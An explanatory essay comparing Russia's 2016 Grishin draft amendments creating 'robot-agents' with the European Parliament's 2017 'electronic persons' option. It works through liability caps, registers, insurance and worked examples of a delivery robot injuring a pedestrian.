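# The Grishin robot law and the European Parliament's "electronic persons": two proposals for giving robots legal status

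## Legal persons, liability and the origins of the two texts

In December 2016 the international law firm Dentons drafted amendments to Russia's Civil Code that would let a registered robot own property and make contracts in its own name. Dentons wrote them for Grishin Robotics, a company of the internet entrepreneur Dmitry Grishin, and they became known as the Grishin law. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study several ways of dealing with damage that robots cause, including giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". Neither proposal became law.

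Both proposals would have extended to robots the idea of legal personhood, which lawyers have long applied to companies.

### Legal persons and separate property

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name, including human beings and companies. Lawyers call this ability legal capacity, and its extent varies. A company can own a warehouse and sue a supplier, but it cannot marry or vote. A legislature can also grant capacity for listed purposes only, and the Russian drafters took this approach with the "robot-agent".

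Suppose a woman founds a courier company with 10,000 euros. The company, not its founder, owns the van, signs the lease and owes money to the bank. It pays its debts from its separate property, a pool of assets set apart from the founder's own. If the business fails with debts of 50,000 euros and assets of 30,000, the creditors share the 30,000. If the founder has limited liability, meaning that she answers for the company's debts only up to a fixed amount or pool of assets, she loses the 10,000 she put in but keeps her house, and the creditors lose the remaining 20,000.

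Separate property does not always bring limited liability. Russian law has a form of general partnership that is a legal person with its own assets, but the partners are liable for its unpaid debts with all their own property. A proposal to let a robot own property therefore does not settle who pays once that property runs out. Creditors also differ in how well they can protect themselves. The bank could have read the company's accounts, asked the founder for a personal guarantee or charged more interest, but a pedestrian hit by the van could have done none of this.

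The "fiction theory", one answer to the old question of why the law should treat a company as a person, holds that legal persons are only creations of the legal order. Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov, the two Dentons lawyers who wrote the Russian draft, published it with a commentary the following year in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Devices in Legal Context* (2017). They report that they paid particular attention to the fiction theory while drafting, and they draw parallels between robot-agents and companies.

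The theory suited Arkhipov and Naumov's purpose because, if the law creates personality, a legislature can grant it to a robot that has no mind or moral standing. The legislature still needs a reason to do so, which the theory does not supply, and a company differs from a robot in that human beings make the company's decisions. Arkhipov and Naumov left it to legal theorists to discuss whether a special, limited capacity for robot-agents makes sense, and they conceded that the legal capacity of robots was probably not yet a pressing question in practice.

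### Who pays when a delivery robot hits someone

Suppose the courier company replaces its van with a self-driving pavement robot, and the robot knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The kind of liability that applies determines who must compensate the pedestrian.

Under fault liability, the pedestrian has to show that someone was careless, for example that the company ignored a reminder to service the brakes. Strict liability is a duty to compensate regardless of fault, so the pedestrian has to prove only the injury and that the robot caused it. Legal systems tend to reserve strict liability for things and activities considered dangerous. Article 1079 of Russia's Civil Code calls these "sources of increased danger" and includes motor vehicles among them. A vehicle's lawful possessor must pay for the harm it causes even after taking every care, with exceptions such as force majeure.

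Product liability falls on the manufacturer. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which was in force when the Parliament debated robots, a pedestrian injured by a robot had to prove the damage, a defect in the robot and a causal link between the two, but not that the manufacturer had been careless.

In a different version of the case, the company serviced the robot on schedule and the manufacturer tested it properly, but the robot's software adjusts itself with experience. Over some months of deliveries, it learned to take that corner fast. Nobody instructed it to do so or foresaw that it would. The pedestrian will struggle to prove carelessness, and the manufacturer will argue that the robot had no defect when it left the factory. Some lawyers conclude that existing law cannot attribute the harm in such cases to any human or company. They call this a liability gap, but other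 lawyers deny that it exists.

In its report to the full Parliament, Delvaux (2017), *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee argued that once a robot can make autonomous decisions, the traditional rules no longer make it possible to identify who must pay. It thought the 1985 directive was too narrow for robots that learn from their own experience and so behave in ways nobody can fully predict. It also saw a problem in contract law, because machines might choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude contracts.

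In other recitals, however, the committee accepted that product liability and the rules on harmful use already apply to robots, and that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Strict liability would be enough in the pedestrian's case, because the courier company would have to pay regardless of what the robot had learned. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* noted that existing EU legislation also applied to robots, including the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive. These directives mainly govern what a firm may put on the market, so they only indirectly affect who compensates the victim.

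Whether there is a liability gap depends largely on how far strict liability reaches in a given country and how hard it is to prove that learned behaviour is a defect. The experts who signed an open letter to the Commission in 2018 disagreed with the Parliament on this point.

### The Grishin commission

Dmitry Grishin chaired the board of Mail.Ru, one of Russia's largest internet companies, and founded Grishin Robotics, which invests in robotics businesses.

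A later press release from the law firm Dentons (2017) confirms that Grishin Robotics commissioned the work, which Dentons produced in December 2016. The firm called the result the concept of Russia's first draft law on robotics. Both authors, Arkhipov and Naumov, worked at Dentons and taught at St Petersburg State University. Arkhipov was of counsel at the firm and taught legal theory at the university. Naumov was a partner and led the firm's Russian practice in intellectual property and technology.

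Arkhipov and Naumov drafted a law early because they thought it would be too late to regulate once fatal accidents became common. They cited recent deaths, including those of a worker killed by a robotic arm at a Volkswagen plant in 2015 and a driver whose Tesla crashed on Autopilot. They also wrote that Russia lagged seriously in robotics and that legislatures everywhere take up new technology late, as they had with cars, aircraft and the internet.

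They also explained why factory machinery had not made the issue urgent. The most complex computer-controlled machine tools hardly differ in principle from robots, but they operate in a closed setting, physically and legally separate from everyone else. The authors expected problems to begin when comparable devices spread into everyday life.

Accounts of the draft's official standing conflict. The Lawyer Mag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots* reported that Dentons had helped a government draft regulations, which the Russian government aimed to enact in early 2017. But the same article names Grishin Robotics as the client and says the document's main purpose was to start a discussion, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to legislate within months.

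Arkhipov and Naumov's own account is the better evidence. They called the text a starting point for scholarly and practical debate, and expressly said they were not suggesting that lawmakers could use it as it stood. They were still revising it later in 2017, well after its supposed date of enactment.

They had also deliberately kept the draft simple. It amends only the Civil Code, although they believed that regulating robots would eventually require administrative and information law as well. For real legislation, they recommended that the state first adopt a policy on developing robotics and then a framework law, for which they suggested the title "On Robotics in the Russian Federation". Amendments to the existing codes and sectoral statutes, from criminal law to road safety and health care, would come third, and changes to ministerial regulations would come last. The Grishin draft was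 a sample of one part of the second and third stages, published before anyone had completed the first.

By September 2017 Dentons had signed a cooperation agreement with Robopravo, a Russian research centre that drafts legal texts on robotics, and the firm credited the Grishin draft with opening the discussion of systematic regulation. *Aspectos éticos y legales del uso de la inteligencia artificial en Rusia*, a comparison of Russian, EU and US law, describes the draft as potentially the boldest in the world, put forward when Russia had no basic law on the subject.

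### The Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament took two years to produce its text. On 20 January 2015 its Legal Affairs Committee decided to set up a working group on legal questions about robotics and artificial intelligence. Members of the committees on industry, the internal market and employment joined the group, which also consulted outside experts. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist, became rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's text and steers it through Parliament.

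Mady Delvaux's draft report of 31 May 2016 already contained the phrase "electronic persons". Six other committees then gave opinions. On 12 January 2017 the Legal Affairs Committee adopted an amended version by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

According to Delvaux, the committee's motives were partly defensive. Member states had begun to consider their own rules, and the committee feared that differences between them would obstruct the single market. It also wanted to keep European industry from having to follow standards set by other countries. It considered civil liability the appropriate place to start, given the state of the technology.

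The full Parliament voted on Delvaux's report on 16 February 2017. The contents list of that day's minutes shows 28 roll-call votes on the report, the last of them on the resolution as a whole. Several concerned recitals on liability, including the one on the failure of traditional rules and the one that raised the possibility of a new legal category for robots. Others concerned employment. Prodhan (2017), reporting for Reuters, quoted Delvaux's disappointment that members had refused to consider the possible harm to the job market. Members had voted separately on a passage that called for a debate on new employment models, including a general basic income.

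The Parliament has published two conflicting counts of the final vote, both showing a large majority. The European Parliament's press release (2017), issued the same afternoon, gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, and Prodhan has the same figures. The summary in the Parliament's online procedure file, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Parltrack, a website that compiles data on the Parliament's work, also gives the second count, but it copies the summary word for word, so it is not independent support. The name-by-name record in the minutes is the authoritative count.

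Parliament voted to request a legislative proposal from the Commission under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, so the vote itself did not change anyone's legal position. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained that the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations but had to give reasons if it refused.

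Even if the Commission had agreed to propose a directive, Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, would have had to negotiate and adopt it, and national legislatures would then have had to write it into their own law. Electronic personality was even further from becoming law than the rest of the resolution, because Parliament listed it only among the options for the Commission to examine. Even so, newspaper readers who came across "electronic persons" in February 2017 could easily have thought a law was on its way.

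### Parallel or borrowing

The Parliament did not take its central idea, "electronic persons", from Russia, although the two texts appeared close together and are similar enough to suggest a common source. The phrase was in Delvaux's draft about six months before Dentons finished its work. There is also no sign in the Parliament's later text that it was interested in the Russian draft. When the committee listed foreign jurisdictions that were considering or had taken regulatory action on robotics, it named the United States, Japan, China and South Korea, but not Russia.

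Delvaux's draft had been public for half a year, so it could have influenced the Grishin law, but there is no positive evidence that it did. None of the twenty items in Arkhipov and Naumov's reference list is a European Parliament document. On robots as possible bearers of rights and duties, they cite mainly American writers, including Peter Asaro, who had asked how the law should treat robots as quasi-agents that take over tasks from people. They also cite a 2016 Russian article on the robot as a "quasi-subject" of civil law.

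The record shows similarities between the two texts, but not that one influenced the other. The Grishin drafters might well have followed the Parliament's work, as lawyers who specialise in technology, even though they did not cite it. Lawyers in both places knew of the same recent accidents and the existing academic debate, and both groups worried that their jurisdiction would fall behind. Both could also use company law as a model for giving rights and duties to something that is not human.

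## The robot-agent in the Grishin draft

The draft that Arkhipov and Naumov published would have put robots into the Civil Code in two places. A new Article 138 would keep robots as property under the general property rules. A new Chapter 5.1 would let some of them take part in transactions and have their own assets and debts. Most of the draft's difficulties come from this double status, because when something went wrong, a court would have to decide whether to treat the robot as property or as a participant.

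### How a robot becomes a robot-agent

Article 3 of the draft defines a robot as a device that can act, decide on its actions and assess their consequences, using information from its surroundings and without full human control. The definition was a stopgap until Russia had a separate law on robotics. It excludes software that makes its own decisions but is not part of a separate device built to operate autonomously, so it covers a pavement delivery robot but not a share-trading program on a server.

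Under Article 127.1, a robot becomes a robot-agent in two steps. The manufacturer first enters the model in a state register. Registration is voluntary and covers the model, not each machine. The owner of a particular robot then publicly declares that it has started work as a robot-agent, and the robot's legal capacity begins with that declaration. Until then, the law treats the robot's actions as those of its possessor. Two identical robots could therefore have different legal status, and an owner could not make a robot a robot-agent if the manufacturer had not registered the model.

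If the model is no longer in the register, the owner becomes liable to third parties for what the robot does, subject to any contract between owner and possessor. The draft has no rule for contracts the robot has already made or property it already holds.

### What a robot-agent could do

A robot-agent could hold separate property, make contracts in its own name and pay its debts from that property. Article 127.6 limited it to the kinds of activity that the Russian government had approved, and the government could add limits within each kind. For example, the government might allow robot-agents to deliver parcels but not medicines.

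Article 127.4 also lets a robot-agent represent its owner or possessor, so that the contract binds the human or company behind it. The owner or possessor must declare this publicly and sign an entry in the robot's information system with a legally valid electronic signature. Anyone about to make a contract with the robot must be able to find out how far its authority extends. If these conditions are not met, the draft presumes that the robot is acting for itself. A shopkeeper who sold to the robot on credit would then be owed the money by the robot, not by the company whose logo it carries.

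Under Article 127.5, the possessor runs the robot-agent unless the contract with the owner provides otherwise, and courts may apply, by analogy, the rules on a company's highest governing body. The possessor exercises control by changing the settings of the robot's software or databases, much as shareholders do by passing a resolution. Owners and possessors may not alter the registered model, and anyone who does so must suspend the robot until the register reflects the change. The article covers only changes that people make, so it leaves open whether a robot that has retrained itself over months of deliveries still matches its registered model.

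In ordinary dealings, the robot looks after its own interests as far as its design allows. Article 127.7 requires every robot-agent to have an emergency signal for legal conflicts that its system cannot resolve. If a shop and a robot disagree about whether a delivery arrived spoiled, for example, the shop can trigger the signal, which suspends their dealings until a human or company that owns or possesses the robot steps in. Anyone who triggers the signal without good reason must pay for the resulting losses.

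Only a human or company that owns the robot may represent it in court, before the police or anywhere else that requires a person to take part. This would be awkward if the robot had a claim against its owner, for instance over money the owner had taken back, because the owner would represent both sides.

Under Article 127.2, the possessor can be a human being, a company or another robot-agent. A warehouse robot-agent could therefore rent a delivery robot-agent. The owner and possessor must put their contract in writing and register it with the state. If a technical fault leaves real doubt about who holds the robot, the draft treats the last human or company known for certain to have held it as the holder.

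Article 127.8 would let industry bodies write codes of conduct that bind the robot-agents as well as their owners. The industry could enforce such a code by changing the robots' software settings.

### Who would pay

Article 127.3 begins by limiting the owner's and possessor's liability for a robot-agent's actions to the value of the property that they own and have handed over for the robot to hold or use.

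The cap does not apply when the liability comes from the robot's nature as property. The draft's one example is harm from a dangerous activity, for which the possessor pays under Article 1079, the existing rule on sources of increased danger. A proposed addition to that article makes a robot such a source if its design or settings make harm more likely because people cannot fully control it. The draft defines robots as devices that work without full human control, so every robot meets that part of the test, and a court dispute would be about whether harm had become more likely.

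In both situations, the owner or possessor avoids liability by proving that the grounds for liability arose from the actions of whoever developed, made or maintained the robot. That party is then liable regardless of fault, unless another law provides otherwise.

Suppose a courier company owns and operates a delivery robot, declares it a robot-agent and gives it 500,000 roubles. The robot orders batteries in its own name for 800,000 roubles and cannot pay in full. The supplier collects 500,000 and loses the other 300,000, because it cannot claim the company's remaining assets. If the company had authorised the robot to buy as its representative, the company would owe the full 800,000.

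On its next delivery the robot knocks down a pedestrian, whose treatment and lost wages come to 600,000 roubles. If the robot is a source of increased danger, the company, as its possessor, must pay the full amount from its own assets. The pedestrian then does not have to compete with the supplier for the robot's money.

The company's lawyer would cite the last sentence of the addition to Article 1079. Under that sentence, the article does not apply when robot-agents act as participants in legal relations and make transactions in their own name, and this robot was delivering a parcel under its own contract. If the sentence covers the accident, the cap applies, and the supplier and the pedestrian have claims totalling 1.4 million roubles against a pool of 500,000. The pedestrian would receive about 214,000 in a proportional split. The draft sets no order of priority, so a supplier who collected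 first could leave the pedestrian with nothing.

| Reading of the draft | Supplier receives | Pedestrian receives | Company pays beyond the 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1079 applies to the accident | 500,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| The cap applies, with a proportional split | about 286,000 | about 214,000 | 0 |
| The company proves that the maintenance firm caused the accident | 500,000 | 600,000, from the maintenance firm | 0 |

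The company's reading is the weaker one, because knocking someone down is not a transaction and Article 127.3 expressly puts harm from dangerous activities under Article 1079. But the wording is loose enough to dispute, and the pedestrian could lose almost two thirds of the compensation.

It is also unclear who owns the 500,000 roubles. Under Article 127.1 the robot has separate property, but the cap in Article 127.3 refers to property that still belongs to the owner or possessor. If the company still owns the money, its own creditors might claim it. The draft also does not specify whether the company is liable up to the amount it originally handed over or only up to what the robot has not yet spent. It sets no minimum sum and does not require insurance, although the government could probably impose both under its general power to regulate robot-agents.

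If a light, slow robot is not dangerous enough for Article 1079 to apply, the person it injures may be able to claim only from the capped pool, even though the victim of a more dangerous machine can claim in full.

The rule that lets robots possess other robots creates another loophole. A robot-agent that possesses a dangerous robot-agent is strictly liable for the harm the dangerous one causes, but it may have very little property to pay damages with. For example, a company could lease its heaviest machine to a robot-agent with almost no money.

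The defence about developers and manufacturers does not settle who is liable when a robot has learned to take a corner too fast. The company would argue that the developer chose the learning method, and the developer would reply that the robot picked up the habit on the company's routes. The draft's only test is whose actions gave rise to the liability, and both answers are plausible.

The defence also gives manufacturers a reason not to register, because Chapter 5.1, and with it this strict liability, applies only to registered models. On a literal reading, the liability extends to contract debts, for example if a programming error made the robot order far too many batteries.

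### Russian lawyers on the proposal

The best argument for the robot-agent is that company law already uses most of the same devices: a public register, separate assets and a governing body. Arkhipov and Naumov called for an early start, arguing that technology develops exponentially while good legislation needs slow debate across several disciplines. They also expected delivery drones to cross borders, which would require countries to agree on some common rules.

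The timing argument is a good reason to publish a draft for discussion. It does not show that robots need legal personality, because lawyers could just as well prepare rules on insurance or strict liability ahead of time.

Some Russian scholars were receptive. Laptev (2019), in *The Concept of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Responsibility for Its Work*, considered the proposal "not groundless". Gadis Gadzhiev, a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court, and the legal scholar Elena Voynikanis made a more developed argument in *Could Robot be a Legal Subject?* (2018). They traced the legal word "person" to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, and argued that for Roman jurists it meant a role, not the human being who played it. They pointed out that Indian courts allow a Hindu idol to own property and to sue through its guardian, and that some countries once treated ships as legal persons,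 which was a convenient way of controlling the shipowners.

Gadzhiev and Voynikanis concluded that robot personality is a practical matter of costs and benefits, above all whether it would distribute liability more efficiently. This is the right test for the Grishin draft, but they applied it to a different kind of robot-agent from the one the draft describes. They assumed that the drafters meant fairly simple computer programs, like the "electronic agents" in a 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts. But the draft excludes programs that are not part of a device. The official commentary on the convention also attributes a program's operations to the person on whose behalf it runs, whereas the Grishin draft presumes that a robot-agent acts for itself.

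In *Ethical and legal aspects of the use of artificial intelligence*, Vasiliev, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) accepted that the law could extend personality to robots through a legal fiction, but found that the draft did not clearly separate the robot's liability as a legal person from the liability that arises from it as property. The pedestrian's case supports this criticism. Vasiliev and colleagues would grant personality only to a robot with enough property or liability insurance, and thought other legal means could achieve the same goals. A funding requirement would help the supplier in the example and would matter even more to a pedestrian subject to the cap.

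A more basic objection is that a machine has no will. Valery Zorkin, who chairs the Constitutional Court on which Gadzhiev sat, said in 2024 that artificial intelligence cannot be a subject of law without will and interest. Gennady Uvarkin, who heads a Moscow law firm, quotes Zorkin and develops the point in *Autonomy of the Person and Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). He distinguishes the autonomy of a person, who sets goals and can knowingly disobey, from that of a system that finds its own way to a goal someone else has set. His example is a pair of Facebook chatbots that developed their own language while negotiating in 2017. They chose their tactics, but Uvarkin thinks only a refusal to negotiate would have shown a will of their own. In his view greater intelligence makes no difference, just as an elephant's intelligence did not persuade a New York court to recognise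 it as a legal person in 2022.

Uvarkin also rejects the comparison with companies, because a company acts through its governing bodies and so its will always comes from human beings. This is a strong argument against recognising a fully independent machine, but a weaker one against the Grishin draft, where a possessor manages the robot much as a governing body manages a company. If that possessor is a human or a company, the robot's actions also result from human decisions. The comparison fails mainly when the robot makes a contract that nobody chose or reviewed.

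His argument that the new status is unnecessary is harder to answer. Companies already exist to set property apart and bear liability, and Uvarkin sees no task for an "electronic agent" that a company could not perform. The courier firm could set up a subsidiary with 500,000 roubles and let it own and operate the robot. The battery supplier would be in the same position as before. The pedestrian could be worse off than under the better reading of the draft, since the subsidiary would be the possessor and might have only 500,000 roubles to pay with. A robot-agent might still be cheaper to set up than a subsidiary for every machine, but Arkhipov and Naumov did not make that case in their commentary. Uvarkin adds that the new status would let the people who really caused the harm escape liability, a charge that Europeans also made.

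### Russian policy from 2017 to 2026

There is no sign that anyone introduced the Grishin draft in the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament. In 2017 Naumov, who helped write the draft, and Andrey Neznamov wrote a model convention on robotics and artificial intelligence that takes a more traditional approach. As Laptev describes it, the convention lists developers, manufacturers, owners, users and public authorities as the parties to legal relations, and robots as the objects.

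The government set out its own position on 19 August 2020, when it approved the *Concept for the Development of Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Technologies until 2024* (2020). It thought the current state of the technology called for gradual improvement of particular liability rules, not radical changes. It wanted more work on who should answer for the actions of highly autonomous systems, and on strict liability, insurance and compensation funds. These measures do not include legal personality for robots.

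The 2020 concept gives more attention to insurance than the Grishin draft does. The government wrote that coverage was either unavailable or unreasonably expensive because Russia had no special rules on insuring robots and AI systems. The concept proposed defining the cases in which liability insurance would be compulsory. It also suggested considering a "black box" that records how harm came about, which would help a court decide whether the courier company or the developer was liable. The concept advised against a single legal definition of "robot" for every sector during that period, whereas the Grishin draft had relied on one.

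A broad AI bill followed on 18 March 2026, as bgplaw.com's *The AI Law in Russia* (2026) reports. It covered the development, introduction and use of AI systems throughout Russia. The presidential council on civil legislation criticised this version, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the government reworked it. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) describes how the bill narrowed from the entire AI market to large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other products.

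The government introduced the new version in June. The Duma passed it on 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. President Putin's signature became public on 26 July, as Kuznetsov (2026) reported in *Putin Signs Law Laying the Legal Foundation for AI Development in Russia*. The law took effect on 1 September 2026, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 March 2027.

The new law's definition of a large model fits poorly with the idea of a robot-agent. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), a large model is a computer program with at least one billion parameters that performs many intellectual tasks at a human level and works towards goals set by a human operator. This definition treats the model as something people use, not as a participant with purposes of its own. The law also differs in focus from the Grishin draft,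 which covered devices and left out stand-alone programs.

The law does not settle who pays for harm either. Before the vote, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the government had moved responsibility for the results of neural networks out of the bill and into later regulations. After the vote, Kulikov and Kapranov (2026), in *The State Duma Has Passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence*, listed what robots may do and who answers for their misdeeds among the matters left for future rules. When they wrote that the neural network now "has the right", they were joking with a line from Dostoevsky, not reporting that the law grants personality. Roman Mezentsev, an IT specialist they interviewed, wanted the future rules to state who pays when a model's false output causes damage, whether the user, the company that deployed it or the developer.

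Russia has partly followed the sequence Arkhipov and Naumov recommended, with a policy document in 2020 and a framework law in 2026, though the law concerns AI models rather than robotics. In *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) note that the law has only 13 articles. They expected the first detailed regulations in autumn 2026.

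## The electronic person in the Parliament's resolution, compared with the robot-agent

Arkhipov and Naumov wrote eight articles for the robot-agent, whereas the European Parliament gave the electronic person one item in a list of six options (paragraph 59(f) of its resolution) and left the Commission to work out what the status would involve. Parliament's reasons for raising the idea are in the recitals, the lettered statements before the numbered paragraphs.

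### Parliament's reasoning

The European Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without outside control. It called this autonomy purely technological, so it was not crediting robots with minds. In recital AB it reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user. It then questioned whether ordinary liability rules were enough and, in recital AC, whether robots needed their own legal category.

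In recitals AD to AI, Parliament repeated the Legal Affairs Committee's argument that fault and product liability can both fail when a robot has learned its behaviour by itself. It also repeated the committee's admission that humans and companies could be strictly liable. The recitals therefore show at most that some victims would go uncompensated in countries that rely on fault and product liability. A legislature could help those victims by making the operator strictly liable, and Parliament gave no reason for making the robot liable instead.

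The committee's concern about contracts, which Parliament kept in recital AG, is a better reason for a new legal status, because strict liability for damage does not determine who is bound by a contract that no human has seen. But none of Parliament's six options includes a rule on contracts.

### The six options

Parliament asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law. The first five options Parliament listed could work together as a single compensation scheme.

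Under option (a), producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to buy insurance, as car owners do. Car insurance covers human mistakes, so Parliament wanted robot insurance to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. Option (b) is a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covers. Under option (c), manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance would receive limited liability in return.

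Option (d) would have the Commission choose between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee when the robot goes on sale and regular payments during its life. A single fee is simpler to collect, but someone would have to set it before the robot had learned anything. Option (e) would give each robot a registration number in an EU register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the contributors and the limit on claims for damage to property.

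Under option (f), at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could "in the long run" have the status of electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament added that electronic personality might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. It did not specify what an electronic person would own, who would manage it or who would represent it in court.

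An annex to the resolution lists what Parliament wanted in the directive. The list includes registration, compulsory insurance and a back-up fund, but not electronic personality.

Paragraph 56 also rules out the status for the robots of the time, because Parliament stated there that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. To protect victims, Parliament stated in paragraph 52 that, except in cases of damage to property, the future law should not restrict the type or extent of damages merely because a non-human agent caused the harm.

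### The injured pedestrian under the European options

Suppose the courier company's robot knocks down a pedestrian in an EU country. The pedestrian breaks a wrist, which costs them 18,000 euros in treatment and lost wages, and the fall destroys a laptop worth 2,000 euros.

If the company is strictly liable and has the insurance in option (a), the insurer pays the full 20,000. Insurance without strict liability might not help, because an ordinary liability policy pays only when the insured is liable. The insurer could argue that the company had serviced the robot properly and done nothing wrong. Parliament left this open and asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which would put liability on whoever was able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects. For a robot that had learned to take corners too fast, that could be the courier company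 or the developer who updates the software.

If the company had broken the law and bought no insurance, the fund in option (b) would pay.

The limited liability in option (c) is riskier for the pedestrian. Suppose the company has paid into a fund that covers up to 10,000 euros per accident. If the limit applies only to property, the pedestrian still recovers 20,000, because the laptop is worth less than the limit and the injury is not subject to it. If the limit applies to everything, the pedestrian recovers 10,000. Paragraph 52 and the reference to property damage in option (e) support applying the limit only to property. But option (c) does not mention property, and the company's lawyer could argue that the limit rests on the payment into the fund and not on the "sole grounds" that a machine caused the harm.

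Under option (f) the pedestrian could claim against the robot, but the money would still have to come from an insurer, a fund or assets that someone had given the robot. Parliament left open whether the electronic person would be liable alongside the humans or instead of them, and the effect on victims depends mostly on that choice. If the company remained liable as well, the pedestrian would gain a second debtor that might have nothing. If the robot took the company's place, the pedestrian could collect only from the robot's insurance, fund or assets. Paragraph 52 would let a court award the full 18,000 for the injury, but it would not ensure that the robot could pay.

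### What changed between 2016 and 2017

Delvaux's committee draft of May 2016 proposed a more ambitious version of the electronic person than the resolution Parliament adopted. Under the draft, electronic persons would have "specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to make good any damage. The adopted text keeps only the responsibility for damage and adds the words "in the long run" and "possibly". The softer wording was already in the report Delvaux submitted in January 2017, so members made the change in committee and not in the final vote. The committee's list also had a seventh option, a way for consumers to claim compensation collectively from manufacturers, which is missing from the adopted resolution.

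The committee also narrowed the role of the compensation fund. In the 2016 draft, the fund could also receive investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services, so a delivery robot could have built up money from its own work. The committee deleted this part but kept the words "not only" that led into it. The adopted option (b) therefore still provides that the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, but it gives no second purpose.

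A less noticed change reversed the effect of autonomy on human responsibility. Delvaux had proposed that the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, the lower the responsibility of other parties should be. That would have left some responsibility that no human bore and an electronic person could have taken on. Under the adopted paragraph 56, the robot's trainer should instead bear more responsibility as its autonomy or capacity to learn increases. Both versions also warn against confusing skills that come from training with those a robot teaches itself. The robot that learned on its own to take corners too fast is still a hard case, because it is unclear whether it had a trainer.

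These changes weakened the robot's legal status, but members also weakened the protection of victims. The 2016 draft called for strict liability "as a rule", under which a victim would have to prove only the damage and its cause. The adopted resolution leaves whether to apply strict liability to a Commission study. The draft's option (c) had also expressly applied the limit on claims only to property damage, which would have defeated the courier company's argument about the injured pedestrian.

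### The two proposals side by side

| | Robot-agent (Grishin draft) | Electronic person (2017 resolution) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Draft amendments to the Civil Code | One option for the Commission to study |
| Main purpose | Taking part in commerce | Compensating for damage |
| Which robots qualify | Robots of a registered model whose owner declares them robot-agents | "At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" |
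| Own assets | Separate property, with no minimum | Not specified; a fund or insurance could stand behind the robot |
| Who pays, and up to what limit | The robot pays from its property. The owner and possessor pay up to the value of what they handed over, but the possessor pays without limit for dangerous activities | The robot pays for any damage it causes, with no limit specified. Contributors to a fund might have limited liability |
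| Registration | Manufacturers register models voluntarily | Each robot in the chosen categories has a number in an EU register |
| Human behind the robot | The possessor manages it and the owner represents it in court | Not specified, though the register names the fund's contributors |

Under the Grishin draft, a battery supplier can find out in advance whose property it could claim against. Parliament's resolution offers the supplier nothing comparable. It does more for an injured pedestrian, because it suggests insurance and a fund and tries to keep personal injury claims from being limited. Under the Grishin draft, that protection depends on whether the robot counts as a source of increased danger.

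The two proposals were more alike in 2016 than they were later. An electronic person with rights and a fund that collected its earnings would have closely resembled a robot-agent with separate property. After the committee removed both, the electronic person was mainly a way to make the robot the party that owed compensation for damage.

The two proposals also differ in who decides which robots qualify. Under the Russian draft, the manufacturer and the owner decide, and a company would have most reason to choose the status when the liability cap was likely to save it money. Under the European idea, lawmakers would decide based on how sophisticated a robot is. This avoids that problem, but sophistication is a poor guide to who needs compensation, because a heavy, simple machine can injure someone more badly than a light, sophisticated one. Parliament also offered no test of sophistication,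 and even the ability to learn was only an optional criterion in its proposed definition of a smart robot.

The European register would be more useful after an accident. A pedestrian who noted the robot's number could find the fund and its contributors. The Russian register would list only models. It would show that the robot could be a robot-agent, but not whether its owner had declared it one or how much money it held. The owner's public declaration might contain this, but Arkhipov and Naumov left its contents to later legislation.

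### Physical machines only

Both proposals are about machines with bodies. The Grishin draft leaves out stand-alone software. In paragraph 1 of the resolution, Parliament wanted the definition of a smart robot to take account of "at least a minor physical support". The resolution's 2016 draft had required "a physical support", and members loosened this condition without removing it.

Suppose the courier company orders its batteries through a program running on a rented server. The program compares suppliers, negotiates a price and places the order without anyone checking it. It cannot be a robot-agent, although the Russian drafters designed the status for this kind of business. Every program runs on some computer, so the condition would exclude no program if a server counted as a minor physical support, as a supporter of electronic personality might argue.

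The resolution's annex applies its protection for victims to "robots and artificial intelligence", but option (f) mentions only robots. Today's software agents, which carry out tasks online without a machine of their own, therefore fit neither status. This omission is a bigger flaw in the Russian proposal, because a program can make contracts without a body but needs one to injure someone physically.

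### What became of option (f)

The Commission first responded on 16 May 2017 with a paper. The National Law Review reported that the paper announced work on product liability and safety, insurance and certification for autonomous cars, and research funding.

On 25 April 2018 the European Commission set out its wider plans in a communication on artificial intelligence. It accepted that autonomous decision-making called for reflection on some established liability rules, and promised an expert group, guidance on the 1985 directive and a report on gaps in the law. The communication's passage on safety and liability does not mention electronic persons. The Commission's accompanying staff paper, *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), describes Parliament's resolution as a call for updated civil liability rules and does not mention the proposed legal status.

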